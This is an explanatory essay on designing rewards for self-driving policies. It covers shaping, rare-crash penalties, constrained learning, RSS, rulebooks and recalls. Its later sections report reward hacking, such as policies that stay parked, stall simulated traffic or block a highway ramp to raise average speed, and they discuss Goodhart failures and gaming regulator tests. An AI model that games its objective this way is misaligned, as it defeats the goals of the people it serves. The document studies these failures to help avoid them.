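In *reward shaping*, the designer adds rewards for behaviour that should help the car drive well. Knox and colleagues found shaping in 13 of the 19 papers they surveyed, and arguably in two more. Designers rewarded cars for overtaking or keeping away from other vehicles, and penalised them for leaving the lane centre, changing lanes or not steering straight. Each of these incentives is usually sensible, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

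Such hints can change which policy is best. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), a learner that was rewarded for riding towards a goal, with no penalty for riding away, rode in circles. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) reduces the problem to a few states in a row. Each step loses 1 point, and reaching the goal earns 100. If the designer adds 3 points for every step towards the goal, a step forward earns 2 points and a step back loses 1. Each trip forward and back therefore gains 1 point, so repeating it forever earns more than reaching the goal.

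Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential. Moving from $s$ to $s'$ then earns an extra reward of

$$
F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).
$$

Over a drive of $T$ steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to

$$
\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).
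$$

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. If the designer sets the potential to zero wherever a drive can end, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ is left. The policy doesn't affect where the drive starts, so the extra rewards change every policy's return by the same amount. Optimal and nearly optimal policies therefore remain so.

In Klassen's example, suppose each step towards the goal raises the potential by 3. Without discounting, a step forward earns 2 points and a step back loses 4. The two steps together lose 2 points, the same as they would with no shaping.

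The potential must be set to zero whenever an episode ends. If the potential is the number of kilometres completed and isn't reset, a car that crashes after 9 km keeps 9 extra points, while a parked car gets none.

Ng and colleagues also showed that no other kind of added reward is guaranteed to preserve the best policies when the designer knows nothing about how the environment works. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends their result to the full set of reward changes that preserve the best policies.

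A penalty for distance from the lane centre can change which manoeuvre earns the most reward. Suppose the car loses 1 point per second and passing a cyclist saves 12 seconds, so passing scores 12 points more than following. The designer then deducts 0.3 points per step for each metre between the car and the lane centre, at ten steps a second. If passing keeps the car 2 metres from the centre for five seconds, the deduction is 50 × 2 × 0.3 = 30 points, and following now scores 18 points more than passing.

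The designer could instead use a potential of −0.3 times the distance from the centre. Ignoring discounting, the car loses 0.6 points when it moves out and regains them when it moves back, so passing is again 12 points better. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* describes the same contrast in robot locomotion, where direct shaping rewards being in a good state, whereas a potential rewards only improvement. One team in Knox and colleagues' survey used a direct lane-centre term for a racing car and reported that the car stayed in the middle of the track even when another line would have been faster.

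The ideal potential for a state would be the highest return the car could still earn from there, but calculating that requires already knowing the best way to drive. An estimate can be enough. If the reward is −1 per second, the potential could be minus the estimated number of seconds to the destination. A car making the expected progress would then earn about zero each second, and a slower car would lose points immediately instead of at the end.

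The guarantee covers only how policies rank. Training may still fail to find the best policy, and shaping can't fix flaws in the original reward. If the reward gives one point per kilometre and subtracts 100 for a crash, driving 100 km still makes up for one crash.

Some dense terms are hard to classify as either shaping or measures of real outcomes. Abouelazm and colleagues recommend combining a collision penalty with a continuous penalty for risk, such as a short time to collision. This resembles the rewards for keeping away from other vehicles that Knox and colleagues counted as shaping. But a near miss frightens people, so a penalty for passing too close can also measure a real outcome. Its weight should then depend on how bad the fright is, and a designer shouldn't change it just to speed up learning.

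### Eight checks and current practice

Knox and colleagues turned these problems into eight checks. Failing any of the first four means the reward has a flaw, while failing any of the last four is a warning sign.

1. If the reward includes shaping, is there a guarantee or a good argument that it does no harm?
2. When people clearly prefer one drive to another, does the preferred drive have the higher return?
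3. Would people accept the crash rate at which driving and parking have equal returns?
4. If a trained policy repeatedly behaves badly, does the reward encourage that behaviour?
5. Does the reward leave out an outcome that matters?
6. Do two terms measure the same outcome? A collision penalty and a charge for repairs both count damage to the car.
7. Did the designer adjust the reward by trial and error to make the trained policy perform better?
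8. Does the published description leave out the reward, the discount factor, the conditions that end a drive or the length of a step?

The seventh check is whether the reward was tuned by trial and error. Engineers adjust most things this way, and so did all eight teams that told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards. But a reward tuned on short training runs with one algorithm may have different effects in a longer run or with another algorithm. The tuning also gives the first algorithm an unfair advantage in comparisons. Knox and colleagues accept trial and error for shaping terms that the designer keeps separate from the true reward, and they accept changes to the reward that follow from a better understanding of what people want.

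The surveyed papers are six to nine years old, but newer work describes some of the same habits. In 2024, Abouelazm and colleagues found that unweighted sums were still the most common way to combine terms. This set of checks was the only method they found for validating a reward, and they considered it impractical to apply by hand to something as complex as traffic. In 2026, Shi and Knox wrote that designers still commonly use trial and error, although the studies they cite are from 2023. Neither paper repeats the crash-rate test, so it is unclear how many current rewards would pass it.

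Shi and Knox propose choosing the weights by asking a person to compare pairs of invented trips, with each answer ruling out about half of the remaining possibilities. The number of questions grows only slightly faster than the number of terms. The method only asks questions that earlier answers leave open, so the answers can't contradict each other, but a mistaken answer can permanently rule out the right weights. The method also assumes that a weighted sum can represent what the person wants. Shi and Knox report no experiments with human judges or trained cars.

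## What if safety, the law and human custom conflict?

Many people would object in principle to a weighted sum that lets saved time make up for a broken law or a higher crash risk. Such a sum is also hard to use in practice, even with perfectly chosen weights, because crashes are so rare that a learning program can barely measure their effect on the score.

### Why rare accidents are hard to learn from

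Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016), in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, consider a car learning to overtake. A drive without an accident earns between −1 and 1, depending on how well the overtake goes, and a drive with an accident earns $-r$. If accidents happen with probability $p$, they contribute $-pr$ to the average return.

Suppose $p$ is one in a million. With a penalty of 1,000, accidents lower the policy's average score by 0.001 points per drive, which one more completed overtake per thousand drives would offset. For accidents to count as much as ordinary success, the penalty has to be about a million, or $1/p$. For safety to take priority, the penalty has to be much larger than that.

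A penalty that large makes the return extremely noisy. Its variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is roughly

$$
\mathrm{Var}(R) \approx p\,r^2 .
$$

With $r = 1/p$, the variance is also about a million, so the standard deviation is about 1,000, although nearly every drive scores between −1 and 1. Measuring the average return to within 0.1 points would take about 100 million drives, or about 10 billion with a penalty of ten million. In any one million drives, there is a 37% chance that no accident happens, in which case the data would contain no evidence of the penalty.

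The argument depends on accidents being as rare in training as they are on the road. A simulator can stage dangerous scenes much more often, and a penalty for near misses gives more frequent feedback. But the designer then has to know how common such scenes are on the road, and a near miss is only a proxy for a crash.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concluded that safety should not be left to learning. In their design, the learned part of the policy chooses a target speed, a position across the lanes, and which vehicles to give way to. A conventional planner then finds a path that fits these choices without leaving the road or coming too close to where other vehicles will be. They tried this on a simulated merge using proprietary software and described the result as a demonstration rather than a reproducible experiment.

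### Setting a limit instead of a price

*Constrained reinforcement learning* keeps safety inside the training but gives it a limit:

$$
\max_\theta \; J_R(\pi_\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi_\theta) \le d .
$$

Here $J_R$ is the average return, $J_C$ is the average cost, such as collisions per drive, and $d$ is the highest average cost the designer will accept. With a weighted sum, the designer chooses a crash penalty, which implies an acceptable crash rate. A constraint lets the designer set that rate directly, and the training algorithm then searches for the matching penalty.

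The usual method is to maximise $J_R - \lambda(J_C - d)$, where $\lambda$ is a penalty called a *Lagrange multiplier*. After each round of training, the program adjusts it:

$$
\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_C - d)\big),
$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size. If the limit is 0.02 collisions per drive and the policy has 0.05, $\lambda$ rises. Once the policy is below the limit, $\lambda$ falls and progress counts for more again.

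Gao, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *CRLLK*, used this method to train small robot cars to stay in their lane, with limits of 5 centimetres of average deviation and 0.02 collisions per drive. In their better version, simulated collisions fell from 0.34 per drive with a fixed reward to 0.05, and deviation fell from 10.4 centimetres to 3.1. In the other version, collisions fell from 0.38 to 0.17 and deviation from 9.9 centimetres to 6.6. These are large improvements, but three of the four results still missed their limits. A realistic limit, such as one collision per million drives, would be much harder to check because the program would need many millions of drives to estimate $J_C$, so the rare-accident problem remains.

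Suppose the cyclist is riding beside a solid white line, and the designer limits time spent over such lines to an average of one second per 100 kilometres. A five-second overtake uses up the allowance for 500 kilometres. The policy would cross the line only to pass the cyclists who delay it most, treating the law as a quota. A limit of zero would remove the quota, but it would also forbid crossing the line to avoid a child.

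The limit also applies only to an average. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that limiting the total cost of a drive doesn't guarantee safety at every moment. Some methods therefore learn a separate multiplier for each state. In *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), the ideal multiplier is zero where the car is safe, finite at the edge of safety, and infinite where no action can satisfy the constraint. An infinite multiplier is a useful warning, but the car can't use the constraint to choose an action when every action breaks it.

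Another option is to correct the policy's actions while it drives. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) describes a *safety layer* that replaces a risky action with the closest one whose estimated risk is within the limit. The estimate is learned, so an error in it can let a dangerous action through.

### A safety envelope around the planner

*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS) instead uses fixed formulas for this check. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) builds RSS from five rules: don't hit someone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't take right of way that others haven't given, be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another. The car can use any kind of planner as long as it obeys the formulas.

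For a car following another vehicle, the smallest safe gap is

$$
d_{\min} = \max\!\left(0,\; v_r\rho + \tfrac12 a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right).
$$

The rear car travels at $v_r$ and the front car at $v_f$. In the worst case, the front car brakes at $b_{\max}$. The rear car accelerates at $a$ during its response time $\rho$, then brakes at $b_{\min}$. The first three terms are the distance the rear car covers before it stops, and the last is the distance the front car covers.

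With illustrative values of $\rho = 1$ second, $a = 2$, $b_{\min} = 5$ and $b_{\max} = 8$ m/s², a car approaching the 12 mph cyclist at 30 mph needs a gap of about 36 metres. At 12 mph, it needs about 10 metres. If the gap becomes unsafe, the car must brake at $b_{\min}$ or harder after its response time, until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. A collision from behind can happen only after the gap becomes unsafe, and braking this way always prevents it if the assumptions hold. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) proved this with theorem-proving software for movement along the road, but not for sideways movement.

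If the car crosses the line to pass the cyclist, it must also keep a safe gap from the oncoming van. That gap is the sum of the two vehicles' stopping distances. Under RSS, the vehicle on the wrong side of the road should brake harder. If the van brakes at 3 m/s² and both vehicles are doing 30 mph, the gap is about 92 metres. They also close 134 metres during a five-second overtake, so the van has to be at least 226 metres away when the car pulls out.

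None of the five RSS rules covers road markings. On a bend, the rule about visibility would discourage the overtake, but on a clear, straight road RSS would allow the car to cross a solid line. A designer who wants the car to obey the line has to add that requirement separately.

The guarantee also depends on other people behaving as the formulas assume. If the vehicle in front brakes harder than $b_{\max}$, the car may hit it. Making $b_{\max}$ infinite would remove this risk, but a car following another at 30 mph would then need a gap of 38 metres instead of 27, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that such defensive driving would obstruct normal traffic. They want regulators to help set the parameter values. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes RSS as a line between assertive and aggressive driving, which depends on what a particular society accepts, so local custom affects the formulas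 through their parameters.

RSS is designed only to keep the car from causing accidents. A car boxed in on a motorway can't prevent the vehicles around it from hitting it. And if every remaining manoeuvre would cause a collision, the five rules don't specify which to choose.

### Ranking the rules

A *rulebook* is meant to resolve conflicts between safety, the law and human custom. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company, described the method in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). Each rule is a function that measures how badly an outcome violates it, such as the number of seconds spent speeding. The designer ranks the rules by priority. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule it violates more, there is a higher-priority rule that it violates less.

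The cyclist scene gives the car three options. The numbers are invented, and 1.5 metres is the required clearance.

| Option | Clearance shortfall | Time over the solid line | Delay |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Follow the cyclist | 0 m | 0 s | 12 s |
| Squeeze past within the lane | 0.7 m | 0 s | 0 s |
| Cross the line to pass | 0 m | 5 s | 0 s |

If the car ranks keeping clearance first, not crossing the line second and avoiding delay third, it follows the cyclist. Swapping the last two makes it cross the line to pass. If the order is line, delay, clearance, it squeezes past the cyclist. Censi and colleagues saw a similar difference when their planner passed a stationary vehicle. It crossed the lane boundary when clearance ranked above lane keeping, and stayed in the lane but passed too close when the order was reversed.

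With a strict ranking of rules, designers don't have to decide how many seconds of delay a metre of clearance is worth. But a strict ranking rules out sensible compromises. If staying off the lane line ranks above avoiding delay, the car will follow a cyclist for twenty minutes rather than touch the line for a tenth of a second. Designers can give two rules equal rank and combine them with weights, but then they have to decide how much of one to trade for the other.

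A rulebook can also leave two rules unranked, so that manufacturers can choose between them. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) treats weighted sums and strict rankings as special cases of this more flexible structure. Strict rankings are particularly difficult to use under uncertainty. Every manoeuvre has some chance of a collision, so if collision probability ranks first, a difference of one in a billion could settle the choice regardless of the line or the delay.

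The right order of priorities can also depend on the situation. *ScenicRules* (2026) gives the example of an ambulance, which may put progress above road rules and drive against the traffic. The car also has to look far enough ahead to know whether it can finish a move legally. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a car that legally begins to overtake a long truck, then reaches a no-overtaking sign before it can move back. A car passing the cyclist could similarly reach a solid line before it can move back.

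A rulebook ranks the rules so that when every option breaks one, the car can choose the least bad option. If an obstacle appears too close to stop for and the other lane is empty, the car crosses a double solid line, because avoiding a collision ranks above obeying the line. Censi and colleagues also tested their planner in a case with no safe option. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s when two vehicles appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, moving slowly towards it. When all collisions counted equally, the car swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more room to slow down before the impact. When avoiding collisions that were its own fault ranked above avoiding those caused by others, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was driving the wrong way.

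Censi and colleagues think the second ranking captures the idea behind RSS. The result is troubling, because a car that ranks fault first will accept a faster crash to avoid being at fault, however much more severe that crash is.

NuTonomy's production rulebooks had about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that fully covering the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals. They put human safety first but considered the order of the other main groups of rules open to debate. They wanted regulators to set the priorities on safety and liability after public discussion.

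### Rolling stops and school buses

Companies have already had to change how their cars handle such conflicts. American drivers often roll slowly through stop signs, though the law requires a complete stop. Tesla's 2022 filing with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037*), describes a "rolling stop" function in its Full Self-Driving beta software. The car could pass through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph if the driver had enabled the function and six other conditions were met. These included good visibility, speed limits of 30 mph or less on every road entering the intersection, and no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby.

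Tesla knew of no collisions, injuries or deaths related to the function, but after two meetings with NHTSA the company decided to recall 53,822 vehicles to disable it. According to the filing, Tesla designed the function deliberately, though copying human drivers could easily have produced the same behaviour. Fortune (2023) reported that a wider recall in 2023 covered 362,758 vehicles and that the regulator's concerns again included incomplete stops, along with speeding.

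Waymo's recall involved a conflict between two rules that seem sensible. Its robotaxis were supposed to remain stationary for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, and to avoid impeding buses and other priority vehicles. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo reported that a car yielding to a school bus could drive on while the bus was still signalling, if its software classified the car as being in the way.

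The software already had features to avoid impeding buses, but the problem appeared only after an August 2025 update changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. A harmful priority can therefore go unnoticed until another part of the system changes. Waymo described its remedy as a change in priorities, with the software no longer putting moving out of the way above staying stopped for the bus. That resembles a change to a rulebook, but the filing doesn't establish whether the software used ranked rules, weights or a learned policy.

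The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 related citations and no collisions, and finished installing the remedy on 17 November 2025. A year later, The Straits Times reported in *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* that NHTSA had opened an inquiry into whether the remedy had worked, because most of the incidents under review happened after November 2025. Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. NHTSA is still trying to determine the causes of the later incidents. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, is separately examining a January 2026 incident in Austin, Texas, and has not yet determined its probable cause.

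### Driving as people expect or as the law says

The best reason to follow custom is that other people rely on it to predict what a car will do. A driver who expects the car ahead to roll through a stop sign may be surprised when it stops completely. *ScenicRules* includes a category of rules for making the car predictable to others, and notes that hesitation in dense traffic can cause confusion. The law often depends on custom too, since a duty to take reasonable care means little without a shared idea of what is reasonable.

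But custom reflects what most drivers find convenient, and a child getting off a school bus has no say in it. The law is at least public, and a pedestrian can rely on it without knowing how local drivers behave. A software update can also introduce the same illegal habit in thousands of cars at once. Waymo's safety board considered how often human drivers improperly pass school buses and still decided on the recall, so it evidently didn't think human lawbreaking was a sufficient excuse.

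Where the law leaves room for judgement, such as how long to wait behind a cyclist, a car has good reason to drive as people expect. If a reasonable custom conflicts with an explicit law, it is better to change the law than to have the car break it. British law, for example, makes an exception that lets drivers cross a solid white line to pass a very slow cyclist. Tesla's seven conditions amounted to a similar exception for stop signs, but a carmaker had written it instead of lawmakers.

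## What do policies do when the reward is slightly wrong?

Designers often don't notice a mistake in a reward until a policy has trained on it. The policy may then earn a high return by doing something they never wanted, which researchers call *reward hacking*. A simple example is a car that avoids collisions by staying parked, which has happened in simulation.

### Cars that stop moving

*DriveMind* (Wasif, Moore and colleagues, 2025) compared its method with fourteen others in CARLA, giving each the same network and a million steps of driving. Two of the fourteen used a reward that only penalized collisions. Their cars averaged 0.37 and 0.43 km/h, covered 4.7 and 14.8 metres per drive, and had a success rate of zero. A drive ended if the car stayed below 1 km/h for 90 seconds, but the reward didn't penalize this, so standing still earned the highest possible return.

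The obvious fix is to reward speed as well. Another method, LORD, penalises scenes that match a written description of something undesirable, and its cars averaged 0.17 km/h. LORD-Speed, a version that also rewards speed, averaged 18.9 km/h and finished 67% of its drives without a collision. But its average collision speed was 2.80 km/h, the highest in the comparison, up from 0.02 km/h for LORD. The lowest, 0.003 km/h, belonged to another nearly stationary car, so ranking the methods by collision speed alone would favour a car that hardly moves.

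The *DriveMind* reward includes a product of four scores between 0 and 1, for speed, lane position, heading and stability. With the full reward, the car averaged 19.4 km/h and had a 97% success rate. Without the product, it averaged 0.58 km/h and never succeeded. *DriveMind* calls the product a critical safety veto, but the car barely moved without it, so the product also gave the car an incentive to drive. The rival rewards in the comparison might have done better with settings chosen for them.

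Simulated traffic can stall in the same way, even without reinforcement learning. In *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents*, Lu, Zhu and Wang (2026) trained a model on recorded traffic to learn which movements go with high or low returns on four measures. A user can then ask for traffic with a higher return on one of them. One measure penalizes speed, so a higher return on it should mean somewhat slower traffic.

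A copy of the model saved early in training raised this return by 51.3, about six times as much as the final model's 8.15. It did so by bringing vehicles to a halt. Average speed fell to 61% of the recorded speed, compared with 94.7% for the final model, and 76% of vehicles were moving at less than 1 m/s, compared with 65%. (In the final model about 63% move that slowly anyway, presumably because many recorded vehicles are parked or waiting.)

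Lu and colleagues say they fixed the stalling, and one other fault, by changing how the model labels its training data. The early model learned about safety and road boundaries only from vehicles within fixed distances of a hazard, whereas the final version's penalties fade gradually with distance. But another model with the old cut-offs and five times as much training kept 94% of the recorded speed, so the cut-offs don't explain the stalling. The extra training, or other changes made at the same time, more likely fixed it. Their other remedy is more convincing. Alongside every return, they report the share of vehicles that stall, the share that leave the road and the speed retained, so a high return no longer counts as success by itself.

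### Too fast, then from lane to lane

In *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Srinivasan, Paras and Bera (2025) wanted to train cars to make other cars crash. They first needed an ordinary car to attack, and they took several attempts to train one on a simulated four-lane highway.

| The reward for speed | What the car did | The repair |
|---|---|---|
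| Points for any positive speed | Avoided collisions but drove too cautiously | Reward accelerating or holding a high speed instead |
| A large reward for accelerating or holding a high speed | Sped up all the time and soon crashed | Make the reward much smaller |
| A smaller reward for the same behaviour | Changed lanes endlessly when the neighbouring lanes were empty | Add points for staying in the right-hand lane |

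In the final version, the car earns 0.5 points per step for accelerating or driving at top speed and 0.3 for being in the right-hand lane, and loses 1 for a collision. Without the lane term, the car earns the same 0.5 points at top speed in any empty lane. Lane changes then don't affect the reward, so training doesn't discourage them. The reward left out something people care about, but this isn't quite reward hacking, because weaving earns no more than driving straight.

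Srinivasan and colleagues judged the final behaviour reasonable, but the formula still has a loophole. A car stuck behind a slow vehicle gets no points for its speed if it follows steadily, but gets 0.5 points for every step in which it accelerates. It therefore scores higher by surging forward and braking than by following smoothly. The researchers report no such behaviour, and a policy would only learn it if the car often got stuck in training, so the same reward might need a fourth repair in heavier traffic.

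### When a more capable policy does worse

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested whether better learners cause fewer of these problems. They used nine proxy rewards in four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, responding to an epidemic, giving insulin and playing an Atari game. For each proxy they wrote a "true" reward, which they used only to judge the results. Some proxies gave a factor the wrong weight, some replaced it with a different measure, and some measured it in only part of the area that mattered.

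In one traffic task, a policy controls some of the cars joining a highway, while simulated human drivers control the rest. The true reward mainly favors short commutes, but the policy is trained on a proxy, average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars a little. Larger ones stopped their cars on the ramp, so nobody on the highway had to slow down.

Suppose there are ten cars and one is waiting to join. If it merges, all ten drive at 26 m/s. If it stays on the ramp, nine drive at 30 m/s and one at zero, for an average of 27. The proxy prefers the second outcome, in which one person never gets home. (These speeds are invented, but the policy faced the same kind of choice.)

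With five of the nine proxies, larger networks eventually got a lower true reward. In four of those cases the drop was abrupt, with a small increase in size producing a different kind of behaviour. Pan and colleagues call these *phase transitions* and warn that results from smaller networks give little sign of them. In a traffic task, giving the policy finer control over acceleration also lowered the true reward, while the proxy reward stayed about the same. In the Atari game, longer training on one proxy first raised both rewards and then lowered the true one.

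In most cases, drives that scored higher on the proxy also tended to score higher on the true reward, yet hacking still occurred. The merging task with average speed was the exception. Its two rewards were negatively correlated, so it is not a typical example.

Greater capability also helped in some cases. One proxy for the Atari game rewarded a plane for surviving without shooting, and larger networks flew better and scored higher on both the proxy and the true reward. (A few policies instead found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, which kept it alive.) Lu and colleagues' result also suggests that capability can help, because the stalled traffic came from the model with less training. The experiments support only the narrower conclusion that improving the learner can't be relied on to make up for a flawed reward and sometimes increases the harm.

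Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies automatically, by comparing each policy's actions with those of a small policy that people had checked. They measured how often a detector ranked a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one. Guessing would give 50%, and each of their three detectors fell below 60% on at least one of five tasks.

### How a proxy and a goal come apart

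*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways in which selecting for a proxy can fail. The mildest is *regressional*. Any proxy contains some error, so the option with the highest score is usually both good and overrated. Suppose a planner picks the path with the highest predicted quality out of 32, and the errors in its predictions vary as much as the true quality does. If both follow bell curves, the chosen path is still better than a random one on average, but only by half as much as predicted, because the other half of its apparent lead is error.

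An *extremal* failure happens when a relationship that holds in ordinary cases no longer holds at the extremes. Faster drivers usually arrive sooner, but Srinivasan and colleagues' first fast car never reached its destination. In a *causal* failure, improving the proxy doesn't advance the goal. Attentive drivers seldom brake hard, but a penalty for hard braking doesn't make a policy attentive, and may only teach it to brake too gently. An *adversarial* failure requires another party with its own aims. For example, a developer who knows which routes a regulator will test can prepare a car for those routes.

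In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when a proxy is completely safe from such failures. They call two rewards *hackable* if some change of policy raises the return under one and lowers it under the other. A small table with invented returns shows how easily this happens.

| Policy in the cyclist scene | True return | Proxy return |
|---|---:|---:|
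| Stay parked | 0 | 0 |
| Follow the cyclist | 8 | 4 |
| Pass with plenty of room | 10 | 10 |
| Toss a coin, then park or pass | 5 | 5 |

The proxy and true rewards rank the first three policies in the same order, so a designer who compared only those would find nothing wrong. But switching from following to the coin toss, a policy that acts at random, raises the proxy return from 4 to 5 and lowers the true return from 8 to 5.

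Skalse and colleagues proved that this is nearly unavoidable. If the policy can be any stochastic policy, meaning one that may choose its actions at random, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or if one of them ranks all policies as equal. The reason is that a policy's return is a weighted sum,

$$
J_R(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} d_\pi(s,a)\, R(s,a),
$$

where $d_\pi(s,a)$ is how often the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later steps counting for less if there is a discount. Randomising lets a designer, or a training algorithm, adjust these frequencies by small amounts. Each reward has a direction of adjustment that raises its return fastest. Unless the two directions are the same, a small step along the first, combined with an equally long step backwards along the second, raises the first return and lowers the second.

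The theorem doesn't imply that training will find such a change or that the damage will be large. In the table, the best policy under the proxy is also the best under the true reward. When the choice is limited to a finite list of policies, useful unhackable pairs always exist. The theorem does mean that when a designer compares a few drives, as in one of Knox and colleagues' eight checks, agreement on those drives doesn't rule out a reversal elsewhere.

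A slightly wrong reward can do only limited harm if its error is small at every step. Suppose the proxy reward differs from the true reward by at most $\varepsilon$ at each of the $T$ steps of a drive. Any policy's return under the proxy is then within $\varepsilon T$ of its true return, so the best policy under the proxy falls short of the truly best one by at most $2\varepsilon T$. With an error of 0.001 points per step and 1,200 steps, that is 2.4 points. This bound is useful only if the error is small in every state that either policy reaches. A reward that omits a 1,000-point penalty for hitting a cyclist but is otherwise correct has an $\varepsilon$ of 1,000, even if almost every drive would receive the correct score.

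### Training on a benchmark score

Benchmark scores are tempting to use as rewards because someone has already chosen their terms and weights. *RAPiD* (Reddy, Barua and colleagues, 2026) used a version of one, the PDM score, to train a planner. It started with Diffusion Planner and trained a faster copy that produces a path in only two steps, which cut planning time from 101 to 18 milliseconds. A separate network, the *critic*, learned to predict long-run scores from examples of driving by humans and by Diffusion Planner. The critic's predictions guided the copy's training. When driving, the copy proposes 32 paths and the critic selects one.

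The plain PDM score fails to penalise some risky driving, which matters when a car trains on it. Its time-to-collision term assumes constant speeds, so a car five metres behind a lorry receives full marks if both are doing 30 m/s. The RSS formula, with the values used earlier for the cyclist, would require a gap of about 77 metres. The NAVSIM version of the score also has no term for the speed limit, so a car could speed without losing points.

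Reddy and colleagues therefore used an extended score from *Diffusion-ES* (Yang, Su and colleagues, 2024), which adds penalties for following the vehicle ahead too closely and for speeding. The speeding penalty may not be new to every version, since *Robust Planning for Autonomous Driving via Mixed Adversarial Diffusion Predictions* (2025) lists the speed limit among the factors that the PDM-Closed planner already considers. In Reddy and colleagues' description, the weight on comfort rises from 2 to 5, the weight on progress falls from 5 to 2, and the new term for following distance gets a weight of 5.

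The planner changed much as the weights would suggest. On a reactive nuPlan test, these were the results on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Measure | Diffusion Planner | RAPiD |
|---|---:|---:|
| No collision | 0.947 | 0.955 |
| Time to collision | 0.912 | 0.925 |
| Distance to the vehicle ahead | 0.969 | 0.980 |
| Speed limit | 0.980 | 0.988 |
| Comfort | 0.979 | 0.985 |
| Progress | 0.937 | 0.885 |

Whether this is better driving depends on the weights. If we count only progress, comfort, time to collision and following distance, and assume that time to collision keeps its original weight of 5, the changes raise the score by about 0.3 points out of 100 under the new weights. They lower it by about 1.5 under the old ones, which ignore following distance. The official nuPlan score, which gives progress more weight than the training score did, fell from 82.8 to 82.1. The safety measures did improve,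 but the critic learned from them, so they aren't independent evidence that the car is safer.

The choice among 32 paths also shows that selecting by a learned score helps only up to a point. Picking one of the 32 at random gave a nuPlan score of 79.2, no better than proposing a single path, while letting the critic pick gave 82.1. Proposing more than 32 did not improve the score further. Reddy and colleagues suggest that the critic overestimates some paths and that a larger set contains more of these for it to pick, which is the regressional failure again. To limit such errors in training, they gave the critic a small weight and stopped it from rewarding paths outside the normal range.

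Keeping plans close to human driving is a common safeguard, but it has limits. Yang and colleagues search for high-scoring plans among those that a model of recorded driving could produce. When they changed the reward to follow a person's instructions, the search produced aggressive lane weaving that didn't occur in the training data. They had requested this behavior, but a mistaken reward could also produce it.

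### Can a designer keep patching the reward?

One reply is that a reward doesn't have to be right the first time, because a designer can train a policy, watch it, repair the reward and train again. Srinivasan and colleagues did this three times, and each repair removed the fault it was meant to. The additions to the PDM score are repairs too. Faults such as staying parked or constantly changing lanes are easy to spot in simulation, where they hurt nobody.

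This works best for faults that show up often. Srinivasan and colleagues evaluated their final policy on 100 simulated drives. A fault that occurs in one drive in 10,000 has a 99% chance of not appearing in any of them. A designer who tracks only collisions might also miss that a car passes within ten centimetres of cyclists.

Repeatedly patching the reward can also fit it to the test. Suppose a designer tries 20 equally good versions, and chance moves each score by about a point. The best of the 20 will score almost two points above the average by chance alone, and the designer will keep it. Measures outside the reward, such as Lu and colleagues' count of stalled vehicles, help to catch this. But if the designer keeps adjusting the reward until those measures look right, the reward will be fitted to them too.

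A stronger test uses situations that played no part in the planner's design. PDM-Closed, the rule-based planner that scored 92 in reactive nuPlan traffic, does much worse on interPlan, a set of 80 harder scenes with roadworks, crashed cars and dense traffic. Reddy and colleagues list its interPlan score as 42, with 9 for overtaking and 0 for getting past accidents. Overfitting doesn't fully explain the drop, because PDM-Closed only considers paths near the middle of its lane and some of these scenes require leaving the lane, but the nuPlan score didn't reveal this weakness.

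RAPiD scored 30 on interPlan, against 29 for Diffusion Planner and 31 for the simple IDM formula. A single scene going from 0 to 80 would account for the one-point gain over Diffusion Planner. Training on the extended score doesn't seem to have made the planner worse in unfamiliar scenes, but it hardly made it better either. If the designers changed the reward to raise the interPlan score, they would need another set of scenes to test whether the change worked.

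## Can the objective be learned from people instead of written by hand?

Patching a reward requires someone to notice each fault and write a new term for it. Most people can recognise bad driving but can't write a formula for it, so researchers have tried to infer the reward from how people drive, from the rewards they write, and from their opinions of drives they watch. But if nobody knows the true reward, there is nothing to compare the learned one with.

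### Finding a reward that explains the driving

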